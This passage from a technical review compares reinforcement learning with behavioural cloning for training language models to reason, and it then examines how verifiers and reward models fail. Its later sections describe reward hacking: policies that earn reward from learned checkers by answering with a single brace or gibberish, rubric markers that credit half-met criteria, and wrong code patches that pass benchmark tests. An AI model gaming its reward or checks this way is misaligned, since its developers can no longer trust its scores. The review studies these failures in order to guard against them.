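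Later papers also report that the choice of failures matters. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), the benefit of adding one failed trace per problem depended on which trace the researchers added. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model more than random wrong answers do, and trains a separate model to write failures with plausible reasoning.

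### Attempting, checking and trying again

Penalising failures also affects when a model stops. A failed trace normally finishes with an end token, so lowering the trace's probability makes the model less likely to stop at that point. Some of that probability moves to words such as "Wait", which begin a check or another attempt. If the model can detect a wrong answer, the longer trace is more likely to finish with a right one, and the reward then makes long traces even more common. Setlur and Kumar call this chaining in a 2025 blog post. They argue that it lets reinforcement learning do more than make the base model's existing solutions more likely, because the base model would rarely write such a long chain itself.

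The argument requires a model that is better at checking answers than at finding them. If each attempt independently fails with probability 0.8 and the model checks its answers without error, it solves 20% of problems with one attempt and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, with up to ten. A model that cannot check its answers gains nothing from the extra attempts, because it cannot identify the correct one, so it can improve only by making better first guesses.

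Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was better at checking Countdown answers than at finding them, but could barely check long multiplications. On Countdown, reinforcement learning made the model's traces longer and more accurate, and it continued to improve when it could write far more tokens than in training. On multiplication, raising the token limit 16-fold added at most 2% to accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on multiplication traces that contained checks. After that, reinforcement learning lengthened its traces and extra tokens helped. But the fine-tuning traces came from a stronger model, so the model may also have learned to multiply better from them.

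When GRPO was run on Countdown without penalties for failed attempts, the number of attempts per trace and the length of the traces stopped growing, and accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO. This is the most direct evidence that the penalties cause the longer traces, at least when the model can check its work.

The token limit during training can reverse the effect. At 4,000 tokens, training also penalised long traces that might have succeeded with more tokens, and the model learned to stop early. A limit of 16,000 made optimisation difficult, and 8,000 worked best. Setlur, Yang and colleagues therefore trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones at 16,000. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%. Pass@32 rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30, so this result is weak evidence that the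 model could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Other studies suggest that much of the checking that models write out achieves little. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first stating an answer. This text took up between 17% and 48% of their tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Usually, less than 2% of the reconsiderations turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures leave out corrections that a model makes before it first states an answer, which may matter more on hard problems.

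*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with its reinforcement-trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the average number of uses of "Wait" per response from 0.3 to 5.7. Inserting such words into the base model's output by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. The researchers then had the base model write, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. A small number of decisions can therefore account for most of the improvement, which fits Wei and Kim's view that a model learns what to do at particular points. But the experiment does not establish how many of those decisions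 are choices to abandon a failed approach.

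## Head-to-head experiments on reasoning tasks

A fair test would give both methods the same starting model, problems, compute and prompt format. Few experiments match all four, and published results conflict partly because researchers have controlled for different things. Some comparisons also replace one of the methods with a proxy. For example, Setlur and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to represent learning from rewards.

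### Training on one rule and testing on another

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a widely cited comparison. In the first, a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model must follow written directions through city streets. It learned to move by compass direction, but the test required relative directions such as "slightly left".

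Both models started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some training by cloning. One then continued with cloning while the other switched to PPO. Both trained on the same rule with equal compute, and a fixed program computed the reward for PPO. The table shows performance on the unseen rule, in percent.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more cloning |
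|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The figures for the card task are the share of problems solved, but those for the street task are the accuracy of single steps. If errors were independent, a model that gets 80.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route 12% of the time, and one that gets 91.8% right would complete it 43% of the time.

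On the new card rules, reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points. More than half of the gap between the methods on text cards arose because further cloning made the model worse. Reinforcement learning had a larger lead when the appearance changed. Training on black suits with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while cloning lowered it to 13.7%. Training on New York routes with reinforcement learning raised performance in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while cloning lowered it to 11.1%.

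The gain on new card rules also depended on feedback. The program returned a message as well as a score, and the model could revise its answer several times. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the unseen rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round at the same compute.

Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not work without cloning first. When they applied it directly to the base model, the responses were so long and unstructured that the program could not extract answers to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance on the new rule when it started from a checkpoint that had been through too much cloning.

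### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

Every training prompt in the card game contained the same rule, so a cloned model could ignore that part of the prompt without penalty. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explains the failure. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

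In a fake version of each test, the prompt announced a new rule but the scoring still followed the old one. On Sokoban with renamed moves, the cloned Qwen model succeeded on 93% of the fake puzzles and none of the real ones, which were scored by the new names. It could still solve the puzzles, but it used the move names it had trained on.

The researchers then changed the demonstrations by varying the rule stated in the prompt and by adding written reasoning before each answer. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

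| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed at random | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning answers | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Cloning answers, varied prompts | 84 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Cloning reasoning | 22 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| Cloning reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief cloning | 55 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

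Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves. But on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, they raised accuracy only from 6% to 7%, whereas written reasoning raised it to 86%. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in training, so reading the prompt correctly is not enough. Combining varied prompts with written reasoning beat reinforcement learning on every Qwen test in the table, but with Llama, reinforcement learning did better at five cards, 37% to 23%.

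This is good evidence that the maximum likelihood objective does not by itself prevent generalisation. It is weaker evidence that cloning can replace reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues took the reasoning traces from a Qwen3 model that they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and kept only its correct responses. The comparison also has no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts. Without varied prompts, cloning the reasoning traces did better than reinforcement learning on the cards but worse on randomly renamed moves.

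RL's advantage may also come from which problems it learns from. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, whereas cloning trains on its solution like any other. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that training on these hard examples makes cloned models generalize worse. They trained vision-language models to classify images and locate objects, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of images and descriptions. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% after cloning on all the data and 58.3% after GRPO. Cloning reached 59.4% when the researchers removed the examples that the model had failed in all eight attempts.

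They also trained models on school mathematics and science problems, with reasoning traces from a larger teacher. Plain cloning scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 53.9% to 53.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping only problems that the model solved in some attempts but not others raised cloning's score to 55.3%. This filter requires sampling the model's own attempts and checking them, which are also steps in reinforcement learning.

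### Matching the number of solutions

Even when both methods train on the same number of problems, GRPO with eight attempts per problem learns from eight solutions to each, while a typical cloning dataset has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied the number and source of the cloned solutions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, including science and planning.

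GRPO raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Cloning one correct solution per problem roughly matched GRPO on mathematics but not on the other tasks. Solutions from the GRPO-trained model transferred better than solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of 70% GRPO-trained model solutions and 30% Qwen3-14B solutions did better than either source alone.

The researchers then enlarged the cloning dataset. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number GRPO had found during training, cloning came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 wrong attempts, to match the total number of attempts GRPO made in training, cloning did as well as GRPO. This agrees with the earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that failed traces contain useful steps. At this size, cloning on a mixture with 90% of its traces from the GRPO-trained model did better than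 GRPO.

Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138 in all. Larger datasets covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on the new tasks. Rare answers also matter in a theorem about a one-layer transformer. If each question has K correct answers, reinforcement learning gives them all equal probability, while cloning can fail on test questions that need an answer that makes up 1/K or less of the demonstrations. In practice, reinforcement learning does not spread probability so evenly. For example, GRPO slightly lowered pass@256 on MATH in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

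Answer format may also explain part of the transfer. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO-trained model 45.7%, and the model cloned from Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. The cloned model's score is far below chance, which suggests that the scoring software often failed to extract its answers. MMLU-Pro and two other tasks on which the base model did poorly account for about 8 of the 10 points that GRPO gained on average.

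As in the study by Lin and colleagues, the best cloning data came mostly from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Cloning can pass on such a model's abilities, but someone has to train that model first.

### Abductive reasoning and reasoning in images

Two other comparisons from 2026 favour reinforcement learning, and in neither does the cloned model imitate one trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) studied abductive reasoning, finding the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. They trained two models on a pool of 2,400 examples, either by GRPO, with four sampled attempts per prompt and a reward for correct answers, or by cloning synthetic rationales for the same tasks. Both methods used the same answer format and the same small set of trainable parameters.

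The table shows the average change over eleven unseen tasks, in percentage points. The last row is a control in which the researchers ran GRPO on general reasoning problems instead of abductive ones.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on abductive tasks | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| Cloning on abductive tasks | −0.41 | −0.42 |
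| GRPO on general reasoning | −0.80 | −1.73 |

For the larger model, most of the gain came from one task, solving murder mysteries, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 56.4%. Without that task, the average gain falls to about 1.1 points, compared with a loss of about 0.8 for cloning. The smaller model improved more evenly and beat its cloned counterpart on all eleven tasks. The control shows that whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning on new tasks depends on what it trains on.

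Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison on a model that takes in and produces only images. A problem appears as writing or shapes on a canvas, and the model solves it by drawing a series of new canvases, each becoming the input for the next. The researchers continued training the same starting model with either rewards or cloning, using the same compute for both.

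On written word problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 130-million-parameter model from 23.7% to 84.6%, while behavioural cloning reached at most 39.0%. The reward came from a fixed check of the answer the model drew on the canvas. Reinforcement learning also beat cloning of the best available demonstrations on the other five tasks at this size, and on four of the six tasks at 33 million parameters.

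These models fit the classical account of compounding errors well, because cloning trains them on correct canvases, but when solving a problem they work from canvases they produced themselves. On arithmetic expressions, GRPO lengthened the average solution from 3.36 to 4.01 canvases, while cloning left the length almost unchanged. With the longer solutions, the GRPO model took smaller steps and made fewer errors in each.

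For the four tasks that combine text with pictures, the researchers used rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of GRPO. The starting model had learned from demonstrations with detours, such as tracing a curve that the question did not ask about. It learned to leave out the detours by cloning its own successful attempts. On one task that required adding up the values along a curve, this raised its score to 43.7%, compared with 35.7% for cloning demonstrations without detours. Because this method discards failed attempts rather than penalising them, the improvement must have come from where the traces originated and how the researchers selected them.

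### Staying close to the base model

Chu, Zhai and colleagues found that further cloning made their models perform worse than before it began, so it must have damaged an ability the models already had. The cause may be that cloning moves a model further from its base model, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training keeps it closer.

The model in the earlier example, which solves x² = 3x by factoring with probability 0.3 and by the quadratic formula with probability 0.15, can serve as the base model. Of the policies that are always right, the one closest to the base model still uses factoring twice as often as the formula. Its divergence, KL(policy ‖ base), is −log 0.45, or 0.80. Sampling from the base model and keeping only the correct attempts gives exactly this policy, and reinforcement learning moves in a similar direction by small steps.

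A clone has to follow its demonstrations. If the teacher always uses the formula, a perfect clone has a divergence of −log 0.15, or 1.90. If the teacher uses a correct method that the base model would choose once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.91. All three policies solve the equation every time, but they differ in how much the model has to change.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task about odd and even handwritten digits. They plotted how much a model forgot against its KL divergence from the base model, measured only on the new task. The points for reinforcement learning and cloning fell on the same curve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

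They also constructed the set of correct labels closest to the base model's own answers. Cloning those labels gave a better balance of accuracy and forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that on-policy sampling is not necessary for retention. In their experiments, forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, not on the training algorithm.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was much weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which covered several language models, training methods and datasets. The correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers estimated each divergence from 100 examples, and noise in those estimates may have weakened the correlation. They still confirmed that GRPO produced a smaller divergence and less forgetting than cloning, and that cloning a GRPO-trained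 model's traces also reduced forgetting.

Penalising distance from the base model during cloning should help if that distance is the main problem. Lin and colleagues tried a KL penalty and a penalty on parameter changes. Both made cloned answers more robust to new instructions, but less so than varied prompts did, and they sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

This account concerns forgetting, not gains on the new task, but it may explain part of reinforcement learning's advantage on unfamiliar tests, where the model needs to have kept its earlier ability to follow new instructions. It also fits Hou and colleagues' finding that solutions from a model close to the base model transferred better than those from a stronger one.

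### Rewards learned from the same demonstrations

In most of these comparisons, the reinforcement learning arm received rewards from a program that checked whether its answers were right. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tests more directly whether rewards help without new information. Its method, RARO, learns the reward from the same demonstrations that the clone copies.

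Their demonstrations consist of questions and expert answers without reasoning. The probability that a reasoning model gives the expert's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is far too many to compute. Cai and colleagues therefore start, as the derivation of DPO does, from the policy that is optimal for a reward r with a KL penalty. To make the expert answers as likely as possible under that policy, they adjust the reward in the direction

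(1/β) · (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers)

Each update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers the reward for the policy's own answers. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, these changes cancel and the reward stops changing. So the method aims at maximum likelihood, as cloning does, but it does this by learning a reward.

One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Both roles are trained with GRPO. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, the policy is rewarded when the critic picks its answer instead, and each gets a partial reward for a tie. The critic also trains on answers from earlier rounds so that it can still reject old mistakes.

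The table shows percent accuracy on a version of Countdown in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. In the second kind of cloning, the base model first wrote reasoning for each expert answer.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Cloning answers | Cloning answers with added reasoning | Learned reward | Program as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
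| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 12.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 32.3 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Training with the learned reward beat ordinary cloning by 13.7 points on Countdown and by 5.6 to 15.2 points on DeepMath. But ordinary cloning taught the models to answer without reasoning, so these margins combine the benefit of a reward with the benefit of reasoning before answering. Against cloning with added reasoning, the margin for the largest model on DeepMath was 8.9 points. That comparison is also imperfect, because the base model's reasoning may have been poor. No experiment trained a model to copy good worked solutions, which would be the strongest form of cloning.

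The critic's access to the expert answer matters too. On a mathematics problem with one correct result, comparing an answer with the expert's is close to checking it against an answer key. When Cai and colleagues made the critic judge each answer alone, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, only 1.2 points above cloning and within the margin of error. Removing the critic's reasoning reduced accuracy to 35.9%.

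The program that scored best on DeepMath also checks answers against known ones. The demonstrations already contain these known answers, but the program adds the rule that only the final answer counts. Cloning has no such rule, so it treats the answer as text to reproduce instead of using it to test many different solutions.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) make a better comparison in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by training the cloned models on full expert reasoning. Their critic learns to score reasoning from good and bad examples. The good examples are expert traces and policy traces that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are policy traces that reach a different answer and expert traces with errors the researchers inserted. Including policy traces in both groups discourages the critic from simply recognising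 the expert's style.

The researchers tried scoring at the end of each trace, every 15 tokens, or at every token. The table compares cloning with end-of-trace scoring, in percent.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5, 7 billion: cloning / reward | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: cloning / reward | Qwen3, 4 billion: cloning / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 70.1 / 85.8 | 66.6 / 80.6 | 76.6 / 90.4 |
| General science (MMLU-Pro) | 48.1 / 48.5 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 53.9 / 55.6 |
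| Medicine | 65.4 / 67.1 | 79.5 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

The learned reward did better in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains in mathematics, about 14 to 16 points, are clearly larger than the noise. Mathematics was also the only subject with demonstrations written by people. Human solutions probably differ more from what the models would write than other language models' solutions do, so copying them may have done more harm.

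More detailed rewards were less reliable. With a score at every token, the Qwen2.5 model solved only 38.4% of the mathematics problems, far fewer than the version trained by behavioural cloning. Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward could keep rising while accuracy did not. They attribute this to errors by the critic, which do more harm when every token depends on them.

Using the same critics to choose among 16 answers improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, without further training of the policy. The critics' scores also indicated where mistakes occurred. When the researchers changed one number or operation in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the score fell within seven tokens of the change up to 86.1% of the time.

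RARO's critic also relies on the expert's final answer to separate good traces from bad ones. Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry too, which has no such answer, and used GPT-5 to compare each model's poems with the expert's. The 7-billion-parameter model won 5.9% of comparisons after cloning, 5.1% after cloning with added reasoning, and 25.0% after training against the learned reward. Matching a final answer cannot explain that margin, although the result depends on GPT-5's judgments alone.

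## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Reinforcement learning improves a policy only if the verifier is accurate on the answers the policy generates during training. Those answers change as the policy does, so high accuracy on the verifier's training data is not enough.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts are right, the verifier accepts 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, so about 95% of the accepted answers are right. On harder problems, where only 1% of attempts are right, the same verifier accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right.

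### Random errors and exploitable ones

Whether a share of 17% ruins training depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains the model on the accepted attempts, and the model learns to copy them perfectly. If the verifier accepts each wrong attempt at random with probability 0.05, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20. The success rate rises from 1% to 17%, 80% and 99% over three rounds.

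Now suppose the 5% of wrong answers that the verifier accepts are all of one kind, such as answers that open with a certain phrase, and it accepts these every time. The first round again gives 17% correct answers. After that, the verifier accepts every answer the model writes, so further rounds change nothing. A plain policy gradient can do worse, because at equal reward it raises the logit of a common answer faster than that of a rare one, and the accepted wrong answers are five times as common as the right ones.

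Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. For random errors, let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. The average reward is then ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one. The difference between them,

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

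scales the learning signal. In the example J is 0.95, so learning is only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers. In one of the studies, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on competition problems even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were the wrong way round (J = 0.2). With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. The formula is not the whole story, because a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

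Errors that a policy can trigger do far more damage than errors it can't. In an experiment on arithmetic, a faulty checker gave full reward to answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar fault gave the reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

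The best-known measurements of this effect predate today's reasoning models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how hard a developer can optimise a learned reward before real quality drops. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They fitted "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

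The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a describes the early improvement and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-N reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, or choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gold score has fallen back to its starting value.

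Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could improve for longer before the decline. More preference data also helped, though proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy more.

Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as the true reward, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any in the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites evidence of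 the same rise and fall in methods that do without a reward model and optimise the policy directly on preferences.

### Learned verifiers for reasoning

In mathematics, a learned verifier usually sees the known answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a verifier can be exploited by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. A fixed program checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone.

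The researchers then fine-tuned the second checker. On a fixed test set, it recognised 62% of the right answers that the program had missed, up from 49%, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 68% to 73%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 updates, its rewards surged while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply, because the policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Even the policy's best checkpoint reached only 55.6%.

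Every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before a verdict was vulnerable to tricks like these. The off-the-shelf model accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of tests, although the policy never discovered this during training. Nearly all the attacks failed against a verifier that outputs only a verdict, and in a single training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. A stronger policy might find weaknesses that the policy in that run did not.

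When there is no answer key, a language model often marks answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with one of two markers, and had three frontier models recheck the results. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weaker marker, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its judgments and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. For the stronger marker, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%.

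These rates gave little indication of what happened in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the marker, all three frontier models rejected a growing share of the criteria that it newly counted as met. The share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the answer met only one half of a two-part criterion. With the stronger marker, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

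A stronger grader could not fix flaws in the rubric. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the base model. Training made the answers more complete, which most of the rubric's criteria rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Fixed programs also err

Programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one. Huang and colleagues measured a precision above 99% for three popular checkers. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because their rules can fail to match equivalents such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, since they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. False rejections waste correct attempts, but a policy cannot use them to earn reward for a wrong answer.

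Tests for computer programs tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, that found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks.

Such errors reduce accuracy in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The usual reward runs the query and compares its result with that of a reference query. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported human-level accuracy after repairing both the data and this reward.

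In the technical report *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a tool that checks whether two queries are logically equivalent refuted 32.8% of the accepted queries on average, and this share did not fall over 300 training steps. One faulty query averaged the prices of a customer's individual items instead of their whole orders, but it passed because each order contained only one item.

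The reference queries were even less reliable. Experts examined about 2,500 training examples and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. Training a Qwen model on the repaired examples instead of the original dataset raised accuracy by 11% and 16% on two corrected versions of the benchmark.

The researchers then changed the reward for another model, Kimi-K2.6. The model now received less reward for a query that the equivalence tool refuted, and lost reward if its reasoning did not work through the background facts supplied with the question. With repaired data alone, this model had scored 3–4% below the human score of 92.96%. With the new reward, it scored 93.8% and 91.4% on the two versions, and 94.2% and 93.0% with a majority vote over 16 queries. Repairing the data appears to have mattered more than changing the reward, although the two gains come from different models.

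The repairs took a lot of expert time. A language model found only 24.5% of the errors, so at least one expert had to correct each example and another had to check the correction.

### Wrong answer keys

Several papers had claimed that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing these, they trained a Qwen mathematics model on only wrong answers. It scored 8–10% lower than the same model trained on right answers, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Making just 10% of the answers wrong lowered the score by about 1.5%. When half the answers were wrong, five algorithms meant to make training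 more robust did little better than ordinary GRPO.

The wrong answers in these keys were mistakes a model had made. The policy already tended to make those mistakes, so it earned more reward when graded against the wrong key than against the right one. Zhu and Kang argue that training then entrenched the mistakes.

Experiments on Qwen models are hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Qwen's training data may have included the test problems, because when given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A gain on an older benchmark is therefore weak evidence that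 the reward improved the model's reasoning.

### Which models learn from weak supervision

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared how Qwen and Llama models learn from very few problems, from wrong answer keys, and from rewards that the model generates itself. The table shows results for three models trained on only eight mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured when the training reward levelled off.

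| Model | Updates until reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama reached full reward first but learned the least. Rahman and colleagues argue that it memorised the eight answers, while the Qwen models kept finding better ways to reason. How quickly a model's reward levels off is only a rough guide to how much it learns, since the general Qwen model gained slightly more on MATH-500 than the mathematics model, which levelled off later.

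For the second handicap, they replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science at 70%, while Llama got worse at 50% and above. These results conflict less with Zhu and Kang's than they seem to, because Zhu and Kang also found small losses at low noise.

Self-generated rewards were the least dependable. Every model rewarded for its own confidence eventually collapsed. Rewarding models for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output, which always matched the majority.

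On mathematics, the successful models' reasoning more often supported their final answers, as judged by another language model. The successful models did not write more varied answers than the others. The researchers tested whether cloning could make Llama's reasoning support its answers more often before reinforcement learning. They used solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning traces or with the final solution only. Llama could then learn from eight problems or from majority votes if it had cloned the reasoning traces, but it improved little or not at all if it had cloned only the final solutions. When 70% of the answers were wrong, even the reasoning traces helped only if Llama had first trained on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text.

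A likely reason is that a right answer earns the same reward whether the model derived or memorised it. If the model already tends to derive its answers, training reinforces derivation. But the reasoning traces also contained almost four times as many tokens, and training on them led the model to write at length, so the experiment does not prove that sounder reasoning caused the improvement.

### Staying near the starting policy

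A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where a learned verifier is most likely to be accurate. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose again that 1% of a model's answers are right and 5% are wrong answers that always pass. Both kinds get the same reward, so their ratio doesn't change, and at most 17% of the final answers are right for any β. If only one in a million of the starting answers were wrong answers that pass, almost all the final answers could be right. The penalty protects against exploits that the base model rarely produces, but not against common ones.

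In practice the protection may be weaker. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that real training moves in small steps, shares parameters across prompts and often uses little or no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty also limits improvement, because it holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

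One way to decide when to stop training early is to compare how probable the policy's rubric-guided answers are with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the best checkpoint. Computing it takes ten sampled answers to each of 300 prompts at every check, but no outside judge.

### Refreshing the verifier

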